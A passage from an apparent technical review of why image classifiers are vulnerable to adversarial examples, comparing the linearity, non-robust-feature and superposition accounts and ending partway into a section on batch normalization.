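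The linearity account would also explain why different networks tend to choose the same wrong class. If they all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, they should fail in similar ways. On images that fooled both a deep network and a linear classifier, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The radial basis network matched the deep network's choice 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that this leaves some of the shared mistakes unexplained.

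The linear account implies a clean-adversarial gap close to the one in the fixed-pattern Gaussian example. Thousands of small pixel shifts add up and move a class's whole distribution of scores by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, even if nothing in the attacked image resembles the wrong class.

### What linearity leaves open

The failure of FGSM-trained networks against PGD suggests that the loss can curve considerably around an image. If networks were close to linear within the perturbation budget, a single full-size step would find nearly the worst perturbation.

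*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. The strict version of the linear account requires a clean image and its FGSM version to lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that the FGSM direction crosses significantly more region boundaries than a random one. This refutes the strict version but does not rule out a looser one, because a network can be almost linear along a path that crosses many boundaries if its slope changes only a little at each.

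A larger omission is that the linearity account does not explain why training produces the weights it does. The same architecture can be fragile after ordinary training and fairly robust after adversarial training, so near-linear components cannot be the whole cause. Something in ordinary training must reward a network for relying on input directions whose signal a tiny change can reverse.

### Robust and non-robust features

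Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because of predictive patterns in the data. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it. Some of these patterns are so faint that an attacker can reverse them without exceeding the limit on how much the input may be changed.

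They defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho > 0$ if it is correlated with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

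$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{\delta \in S} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second even for $\gamma = 0$. It helps classify clean images, but under attack it points to the wrong class on average.

For a linear feature $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the formula from the linear account gives the exact loss of usefulness, from $\rho$ to $\rho - \varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. For example, if average brightness varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.125, scaling it to unit variance makes $\sum_i|w_i|$ equal to 1/0.125, or 8, and a perturbation budget of 8/255 reduces its usefulness by about 0.25. In a fine pattern of plus and minus signs, neighbouring pixels mostly cancel. If the average along this pattern has a standard deviation of only 0.0045, as it would with the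 independent pixels of the Gaussian example, the same budget reduces the feature's usefulness by about 7. Since $\rho$ cannot exceed 1, no feature of that kind can be robust, however well it predicts the label.

Non-robust features are thus likely to lie in directions along which natural images vary very little. Ilyas and colleagues proved a version of this for two classes with Gaussian distributions. The classifier is vulnerable in that setting because its measure of distance magnifies directions with little variation, while the attacker's weights all directions equally. For a fixed total variance, the damage is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction. Adversarial training acts as if the data had extra variance, which makes the classifier less sensitive to low-variance directions even where they are informative.

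### Training on relabelled adversarial images

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues showed that such features exist in real photographs by making them the only useful information in a training set.

1. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on clean CIFAR-10 images in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image they picked a target class, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list, so that every dog, for example, got the target "frog".
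3. They ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network predict the target. The total change had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, or about 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly.
4. They labelled the attacked image with the target class. To a person, the result is a set of ordinary photographs with wrong labels.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels, without any adversarial training, and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

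The second network learned to recognise real frogs, which it could not have done if adversarial perturbations exploited only quirks of the first network. The experiment also worked on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

| Training set | Clean test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
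| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, next-class targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class result is more convincing, despite its lower accuracy, because visible features can leak into the new labels when targets are random. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then shifts it by 0.1 towards whichever label was drawn. That small correlation is enough for a network to learn the feature. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy on a random-target set.

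With next-class targets, leakage cannot help in this way, because the visible features now indicate the wrong class. If a network trained on dogs labelled "frog" learned that a dog's shape means "frog", it would call a clean dog a frog. If it learned instead that the faint pattern added by the attack means "frog", it would call a clean dog a dog, provided that real dogs carry the faint pattern for "dog". Ilyas and colleagues found that the network gave the true label to 43.7% of clean test images and the shifted label to 16.2%. When they repeated the procedure with attacks on an adversarially trained network, these figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. This reversal fits the account, since a robust network should have few non-robust features for an attack to alter.

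The experiment also addresses a weakness in the definitions. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, constructed a feature that combines a robust, useful signal with a fragile one that predicts nothing. The combined feature counts as useful and non-robust under the definitions. But an attack would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the next-class set would learn nothing from it that helps on clean images. Reaching 43.7% accuracy therefore requires fragile patterns that are predictive on their own.

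Non-robust features offer a fairly natural explanation of attack transfer. Networks trained on similar data will find similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that alters those features will fool them all. Among five architectures, those that learned more from the relabelled set were also fooled more often by adversarial examples from the original ResNet-50.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target version on five sets of small medical images. Networks trained only on the relabelled images beat chance on all five. On tissue slides they reached a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 59.24%, where guessing would give 11%. Leakage may account for part of this, because the targets were random. Adversarial training, which makes networks rely less on non-robust features, lowered clean accuracy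 on the tissue slides from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised accuracy on versions with blur, noise and other artificial corruptions from 24.89% to 45.78%. Patterns that help on images from the same source can evidently lower accuracy once the images change, even without an attacker.

### The robustified dataset

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training data should make an ordinarily trained network robust. Ilyas and colleagues could not edit features directly, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. Let $g(x)$ be the activations of its second-to-last layer. For each training image $x$ they started from a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to solve

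$$\min_{x_r} \left\| g(x_r) - g(x) \right\|_2.$$

They gave the result $x_r$ the label of $x$. The robust network's features for $x_r$ are close to those for $x$, but everything this network does not use comes from the random starting image and should be unrelated to the label. As a control, they built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each set without adversarial examples and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with limits on the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

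| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

This transfers robustness through the data. The new network receives no weights or output probabilities from the robust one, yet it keeps more than half of the robust accuracy at the smaller budget. Networks with batch normalization, which some researchers link to non-robust features, became partly robust when trained on the new data, so that component cannot be the only cause of vulnerability.

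Much robustness is still lost. In a version of the experiment that started from noise, the new network had robust accuracy of 77.33% on the robustified images it was trained on, 62.49% on new robustified images and 48.27% on ordinary test images. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the first drop to imperfect generalisation and the second to distribution shift between robustified and natural images. This shift differs from the gap between clean and adversarial inputs.

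Later tests that limited the change to each pixel gave much less favourable results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, reported 12.37% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 for an ordinary network trained on robustified images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found 2.0% at the standard budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. These attacks are larger, since changing every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.7. The robustified data therefore support the claim that features matter, but they do not show that cleaning the data is enough. Crawford and colleagues also found that the filtering left some non-robust features in the robustified images.

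### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The relabelling experiment shows that standard attacks alter useful features. It cannot show that every adversarial example does. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that don't. The method attacks one network $f$ while keeping an ensemble of ten others, $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, on the correct label. Starting from a clean image with label $y$ and aiming for target $t$, it searches within the budget for an image with a low value of

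$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y).$$

If a perturbation added real evidence for the target class, the ensemble would respond to it too and the second term would rise. The search therefore favours changes that affect $f$ alone. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the resulting images fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time, almost as often as PGD. But they produced the target label in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

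Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with these images. The new network gave the true label to 2.5% of clean test images and the shifted label to 75.9%. It had learned from the visible content and learned almost nothing useful from the perturbations.

A second construction has no fragile patterns in the data. The images are entirely black or entirely white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can be robust to changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and a change of 0.01 then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

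Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who proposed the feature account, replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They had argued that fixing the bugs in networks would not eliminate adversarial examples, because useful non-robust features would remain. They also thought Nakkiran's result supported their account, because the examples that failed to transfer were also the ones that taught a new network nothing. Their reply seems right, and it leaves little disagreement about whether adversarial examples can come from both bugs and features.

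They also argued that leakage could not explain their own result, because their networks learned the faint patterns better than the misleading visible ones. Which patterns a network learns better depends on the attack. In Nakkiran's replication with ordinary PGD at 8/255, the new network gave the true label to 23.7% of clean images and the shifted label to 40.4%, so the faint patterns were still informative, but the visible ones had more influence.

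Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to measure how common the two kinds are in practice. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average output on the clean image and on its adversarial version. They divided this difference by the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the copies' output also changes as if the image showed a different kind of object. A value near 0 points to a bug specific to the attacked network.

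On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, a sizeable share of the successful examples at very small budgets were bugs. Beyond a certain budget, PGD mostly altered features. Adversarial training protected well against bugs, and attackers needed a budget of about 32/255 to alter the features of a robust CIFAR-10 network to a similar extent. Bugs were also more fragile. When the researchers applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, examples designed not to transfer went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time, while ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time.

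The measure counts agreement between copies as evidence that a pattern exists in the data. But copies with the same architecture could also share a flaw unrelated to the data, such as in how they pack many features into few dimensions, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes as the cause of adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues also describe bugs and features as the ends of a continuous range, so the exact share of each depends on where one sets the boundary.

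### Are non-robust features really alien?

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argued in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features, the features that adversarial perturbations exploit, respond to small parts of visible patterns. For example, a network might recognise a dog partly by the texture of its nose, which is visible but small enough for an attacker to overwrite. Adversarial perturbations look like noise, which suggests the alternative explanation that non-robust features respond to artefacts of the dataset that are independent of anything visible.

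To separate the two possibilities, they combined the earlier constructions. They trained networks on relabelled adversarial images, in which only non-robust features were useful. They then tested the networks on robustified images, which should contain only robust features. If the non-robust features were independent artefacts, accuracy should be no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, accuracy was 21% to 23% with random targets, but only 11% to 14% with permuted labels, which control for leakage. With the same control, the result was stronger on nine ImageNet classes, at 22% to 24% where chance is 11%.

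Springer and colleagues concluded that robust and non-robust features are entangled, meaning that they respond to the same underlying patterns. But the controlled CIFAR-10 margin is small, and their argument holds only if the robustified test images contain no non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues found such features in robustified training images, so part of the above-chance accuracy may come from non-robust features that the filter didn't remove. Entanglement is plausible for some features, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

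*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) tested how well attacks transfer between networks, using ImageNet examples aimed at a chosen class with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Examples made for an ordinary ResNet-50 produced the chosen class in VGG16, another convolutional network, 40.0% of the time. When the source network had been trained to resist very small perturbations, this rose to 78.8%. Against ViT, which has a quite different architecture, success rose from 3.9% to 33.4%. It seems that ordinary networks each pick up their own set of fragile details, while a slightly robust network relies on patterns that most of them share.

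How a network is trained also affects which fragile details it learns. Li and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 training set containing only the non-robust features of a network trained with labels. They used it to train networks by self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, and added a final classification layer. In the worst case, accuracy was 31% of what the same method achieved on natural images, compared with 79% for robust features. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts and not "real" features. That conclusion depends partly on definitions, because Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful feature includes any pattern that predicts labels on new images, even if only one training method exploits it. In practice, changing how a backbone is pretrained may change which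 adversarial inputs are relevant.

### A changed relation between features and labels

On the feature account, an adversarial image contains real evidence for the wrong class. For a useful, non-robust feature $f$ and a strong enough attack,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] > 0 \quad \text{on clean images, but} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] < 0 \quad \text{on adversarial ones.}$$

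The sign of the relation between feature and label has changed, but the feature's values need not be unusual. Suppose $f$ is high for frogs and low for dogs, and an attacker gives each class the values of the other. As with the exchanged cat and dog photographs, the overall distribution of $f$ stays the same, so a two-sample test on $f$ alone would not detect the change. The combination of a dog's shape with a frog's faint texture is unusual, however. This differs from covariate shift as Song and colleagues proposed it, because the main change in terms of what the network measures is in what a feature value implies about the label.

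Such an exact swap cannot explain the whole gap, though. If attacked dogs had the same activations as clean frogs, and the mix of predicted classes stayed about the same, tests on activations would detect little. Yet Gao, Zhou and their colleagues did detect differences in activations. Attacks probably push features beyond their natural range, as expected from the linear account, since the scores keep changing as the perturbation grows. Bugs add changes that are specific to one network and carry no evidence for any class. The measured gap is therefore likely a mixture of these effects, and we cannot tell from its size alone how much of it is a changed relation between features and labels.

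Clean images can also contain misleading evidence. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identified unmodified test images that robust networks classify better than ordinary ones do, and attributed the ordinary networks' errors to non-robust features that happen to indicate the wrong class. An attack deliberately creates this conflict between non-robust features and the correct class in almost every image.

The accounts have different implications for robustness transfer. If adversarial inputs mainly shifted activations, correcting the means and variances inside the receiving network might recover robustness. This correction cannot restore a relation between a feature and the label that has changed sign. The feature account also suggests that robustness can be lost without a mismatch in activation statistics. A robust backbone has learned not to rely on non-robust features, but these features also predict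 labels on clean images of the new task, so fine-tuning on those images encourages the network to use them again.

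## Explanations from features that share dimensions

The linear account does not explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. The feature account attributes this to the data, while a third account attributes it to how the network stores features. In this account, a feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of fur, that a layer stores as a direction in its activations. A layer may store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then overlap, so one feature affects the reading of another, which is called interference, and an attacker can change one feature by pushing on many others.

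### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer of two neurons has to store three features with values $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. Two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions, so the most even arrangement puts the three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

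The layer's activations are $h = x_1v_1 + x_2v_2 + x_3v_3$. The next layer reads feature 1 by measuring $h$ along $v_1$. Since the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, it gets

$$v_1^\top h = x_1 - 0.5x_2 - 0.5x_3.$$

The last two terms are interference, but they cause no errors on most inputs. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, a common network component that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into the correct values 1, 0 and 0. Errors appear when features coincide, so if features 1 and 2 both have value 1, each comes out as 0.5. But if each feature is independently present in 5% of inputs, two or more coincide in only 0.7% of them, so the layer stores a third feature with few errors.

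An attacker can make features coincide on purpose. If each feature had its own dimension, changing every feature by up to $\varepsilon$ could move the reading of feature 1 by at most $\varepsilon$. With the shared dimensions, lowering $x_1$ by $\varepsilon$ and raising $x_2$ and $x_3$ by $\varepsilon$ lowers the reading by $2\varepsilon$. Half of this drop comes from features 2 and 3, which are unrelated to feature 1. This is the formula from the linear account, $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, with weights 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and superposition gives a reason why the last two are not zero.

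If the budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the change, the reading moves by $\sqrt{1.5}\,\varepsilon$, or about $1.22\varepsilon$. For $n$ directions of length 1 spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the factor is $\sqrt{n/m}$, which is about 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

### Toy models

The link to adversarial examples comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to squeeze a list of feature values $x$ through a narrow layer and reconstruct it:

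$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. In other toy models, the features formed triangles and tetrahedra.

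Each stored feature's column has a length of about 1, so dividing the sum of the squared weights by the number of dimensions gives the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues attacked the networks by changing inputs by up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They pointed out that even unlimited training data need not help, because superposition is still the best solution for sparse data (data whose features are usually absent). But they hesitated to say how much superposition matters for adversarial examples in practice.

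Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 toy models, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied how often each feature was present, from 100% of inputs to 10%. Sparser features led to more superposition and more vulnerability. Under the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, vulnerability correlated with features per dimension at about 0.99. A gradient attack gave the same general trend, with an unexplained dip where the features formed opposite pairs.

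Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs on which the models are attacked, which complicates this comparison. Gorton and Lewis argued that the bias should work against their result, since sparser inputs leave more ReLUs at zero, where small changes have no effect. In a second experiment, which partly avoids the problem, they trained new models at the same sparsity levels on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

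The robust models were often even less vulnerable than expected from their number of features per dimension, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too. Adversarial training also doesn't remove superposition easily. Elhage and colleagues had to use attacks of 80% of the input's length to eliminate it from their toy models.

### Evidence from trained networks

Nobody has a list of the features in a real image classifier, so researchers have to estimate them, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each unit corresponds to one feature.

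Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on Salman and colleagues' ImageNet ResNet-18s, one trained normally and the others trained against adversarial perturbations with Euclidean budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active units, the autoencoders had lower reconstruction error on more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpreted as less superposition. For the last group of layers, an average of 126 units were active on clean images, 128 on FGSM images and 351 on PGD images, measured over 100,000 images of each kind.

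This count is another measurement of the clean-adversarial gap, and it agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the gap is larger in late layers. It also suggests that the gap consists of feature combinations that clean images rarely produce. Under superposition, an attack works by activating many features together in such combinations, so the gap would be a by-product of the attack's method. Some of the extra units may be artefacts, though, because an autoencoder fitted to ordinary activations can behave oddly on unusual ones.

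The reconstruction result is also indirect. Gorton and Lewis could not think of another change that would lower the error, but less varied activations are a fairly obvious candidate. A robust network ignores much of the fine detail in an image, so its activations may vary less and be easier to reconstruct, whether or not its features overlap less.

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Elimadi trained one copy further on ordinary text and another on a mix of ordinary text and attacks that perturb the model's numerical representation of each word. The autoencoder's error was 2.65% lower for the robust copy, and 26% fewer units were active on a task of choosing between two names in a sentence. This extends the result beyond images but relies on the same kind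 of estimate.

A different estimate gives a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured how evenly activation is spread over an autoencoder's units. If unit $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of all activation, the effective number of features is

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right).$$

Four equally active units give $F = 4$, while four units with 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the activity give about 2.6. Their measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons.

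Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes raised the number of effective features. If superposition caused vulnerability in a simple way, the number should always fall. On simple images with two classes, it rose to as much as twice its original value, while with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. The effect also depended on network size. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them even on ten-class problems. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in late layers rose up to fourfold.

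The conflict with Gorton and Lewis may be smaller than it looks. ImageNet has a thousand classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, and Bereska and colleagues found that harder tasks shift the effect towards fewer features. The effective count of features also doesn't measure how much they interfere, so a robust network could store more features in a less harmful arrangement. But the results do show that more robust networks don't always have less superposition by this measure.

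The causal claim is therefore well supported only in toy models, where changing superposition changes vulnerability and adversarial training changes superposition. In ResNet-18, there is evidence only for the effect of adversarial training on superposition, and that evidence relies on an estimate. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that no method exists for directly changing superposition in a real network, so they cannot determine how much of the network's vulnerability is caused by superposition.

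### From correlated data to transferable attacks

Interference could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that correlations in the data influence how a network arranges its features, so networks trained on similar data would share weaknesses. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested each step of this idea in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

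They began with an artificial task in which every input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. The network maps the inputs through a matrix $W_e$ into a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, then scores each class $c$ by measuring the layer's activations along a direction $w_c$. Because the correct answer is known for every input, an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one. For a given Euclidean budget, the change that most raises the score of a target class $t$ over that of the source class $s$ is

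$$\delta \propto W_e^\top(w_t - w_s).$$

After training, the network maps the evidence for each class $c$ to a direction close to $w_c$. The best attack therefore changes that evidence in proportion to the overlap between $w_c$ and $w_t - w_s$.

Two networks with the same number of classes and dimensions can respond very differently to the same attack, depending on how their class directions are arranged. Suppose each has three classes in two dimensions, with $w_1 = (1,0)$ and $w_2 = (0,1)$ as the directions of classes 1 and 2, and consider an attack from class 1 to class 2. If class 3 has direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, its overlap with $w_2 - w_1$ is zero, so the attack does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 has direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, the overlap is $-\sqrt{2}$, so the attack changes the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for class 1 or class 2, whose overlaps are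 −1 and 1.

PGD found attacks that nearly matched the predicted ones. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. It was about zero for random changes.

Stevinson and colleagues then varied the correlations in the training data. In one version the inputs were independent, in another they were active in pairs, and in a third the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours tended to be active together. Stronger correlations made separately trained networks arrange their features more similarly. With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the correlation between two networks' sets of feature overlaps averaged 0.18 for independent inputs, 0.47 for paired ones and 0.92 for the cycle. Attack transfer also rose, from 5% to 33% to 98%.

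The arrangements don't have to match exactly. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, with $W_e' = QW_e$ and $w_c' = Qw_c$ for a rotation $Q$, the best attack is the same for both:

$$(QW_e)^\top Q(w_t - w_s) = W_e^\top(w_t - w_s).$$

Ilyas and colleagues attributed attack transfer to non-robust features that networks share. In this artificial task, all the networks used the same kinds of input and solved the same problem, yet transfer ranged from 5% to 98%. At least in this task, then, networks must both share features and arrange them in similar ways for attacks to transfer.

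When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Robust accuracy fell as the number of classes per dimension rose. It was 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions but 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions, so the number of classes alone cannot explain the drop. Stevinson and colleagues concluded that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but they did not conclude that it is necessary.

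Their results on photographs are less clear. They trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, and inserted a narrow layer before the final classification layer. For each successful attack, they compared the strength of its push on each class's score with the overlaps used in the theory, leaving out the source and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. In an ordinary transformer without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

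Some of that correlation follows from the set-up, because both quantities depend on the same class directions and two dimensions leave few ways to raise one class over another. More importantly, predicting the shape of an attack does not explain why it succeeds. With a budget of 2/255, robust accuracy hardly depended on the width of the layer.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Average overlap between classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
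|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues used these accuracies to argue that a lack of capacity does not fully explain the vulnerability. As the layer narrowed, accuracy on blurred and noisy images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, along with clean accuracy, while robust accuracy was low throughout. But the same figures are evidence against overlapping class directions as the main cause, because reducing the overlap by a factor of five barely improved robust accuracy. Of the images that the network classified correctly when clean, it still classified about 20% correctly under attack with 2 dimensions and only 15% with 10. Interference between features in earlier layers could still be responsible, but this experiment did not measure it.

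### Dropping non-robust features

Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduces superposition but did not show why. Elimadi (2026) proposed in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that this training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the same number of dimensions.

Elimadi used the same toy model, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and counted a feature as dropped if its column in $W$ was shorter than 0.01. At each of four sparsity levels between 78% and 90%, adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones. To find out which ones, Elimadi built a dataset in which 30 of the 100 features, chosen at random, were robust, with values multiplied by 6, and the other 70 were non-robust, with values multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity level, while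 the ordinary models dropped none at the two highest levels.

The match is exact, but the dataset makes it easy to achieve. In this dataset, "non-robust" only means small. The attack's budget was 10% of the average input's length, or roughly 0.9 or more, while a non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker could erase or fake any of them. Dropping them also adds little to the loss, because the loss is squared error and a feature 30 times smaller contributes about 900 times less to it. The task also has no labels, while the definition of Ilyas and colleagues requires a non-robust feature to predict a label. Elimadi acknowledges that the dataset only approximates their distinction.

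The result partly reconciles the two accounts by showing how the same training could both remove fragile features and reduce superposition. However, it also weakens one argument for superposition as a cause. If a network becomes robust by dropping fragile features, the reduction in superposition may be a side effect that adds nothing to its robustness.

Other evidence suggests that each cause can produce vulnerability without the other. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, every input was genuine evidence and no class had weaker evidence than the others, so crowding alone made the network vulnerable. The logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked had no hidden layer in which to crowd features, yet FGSM fooled it almost every time. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also conclude that controlled experiments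 link shared directions to vulnerability, but they consider it unresolved whether deep networks in general need this mechanism to be vulnerable, or how common it is.

The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is harder to explain by interference alone. If an attack turned a dog into a "frog" only by activating unrelated features, a new network trained on the result would learn nothing useful about real frogs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the interfering features are themselves useful, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that an attack that exploits interference may also add some real evidence for the target class, which a new network could learn from. In the example with three features, half of the change in the reading came from feature 1 itself.

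### A hypothesis about robustness transfer

If a network's robustness depends partly on how it arranges its features, a transfer that changes the arrangement could destroy that robustness. Fine-tuning on clean images might change the arrangement because interference between features rarely causes errors on clean images, so the training loss would barely penalize new features for overlapping with old ones. A robust network could then lose its robustness even if its clean accuracy improved.

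A smaller student network may also have too few dimensions to copy its teacher's arrangement of features, and matching the teacher's output probabilities does not force it to find an equally robust one. The drop in robust accuracy that Stevinson and colleagues measured in crowded layers fits this idea, as does Bereska and colleagues' finding that adversarial training no longer increased the number of effective features in the late layers when they narrowed the ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width. Narrow networks may therefore have to become robust in a different way from wide ones.

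None of these papers tests the hypothesis. In the closest experiment, Stevinson and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on millions of other images and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged the ten classes similarly in every run. The fine-tuned ones spaced the classes almost evenly, in an order that varied from run to run. Pretraining can evidently change how a network arranges the same classes. But the pretrained transformer was not adversarially trained, and the experiment did not measure whether robustness changed with the arrangement.

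A direct test would be to fine-tune a robust backbone on clean images while tracking its robust accuracy and the overlaps between its features. The test would also have to identify which features the network added, because returning non-robust features would increase the crowding even if their fragility alone caused the loss of robustness.

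## Normalization layers and the two-domain hypothesis

The most specific version of the argument from the clean-adversarial gap is that the same means and variances in batch normalization (BN) layers cannot suit both clean and adversarial images. Researchers can test this fairly easily by giving each kind of image its own BN layers, or only its own BN statistics, and sharing the rest of the network.

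### Clean images that lower robust accuracy

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained ResNet-152, a 152-layer image classifier, on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They used a targeted attack, which perturbed images to make the network predict a class picked at random from the thousand in ImageNet. They ran 30 steps of PGD during training and 2,000 during testing.

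Xie and Yuille first trained a network jointly on clean and adversarial images, weighted equally as in Goodfellow and colleagues' work, and it reached 20.9% robust accuracy. When they removed all the clean images, robust accuracy rose to 39.2%. The improvement wasn't steady, though, since robust accuracy was only 15.3% with 60% of the clean images left in.

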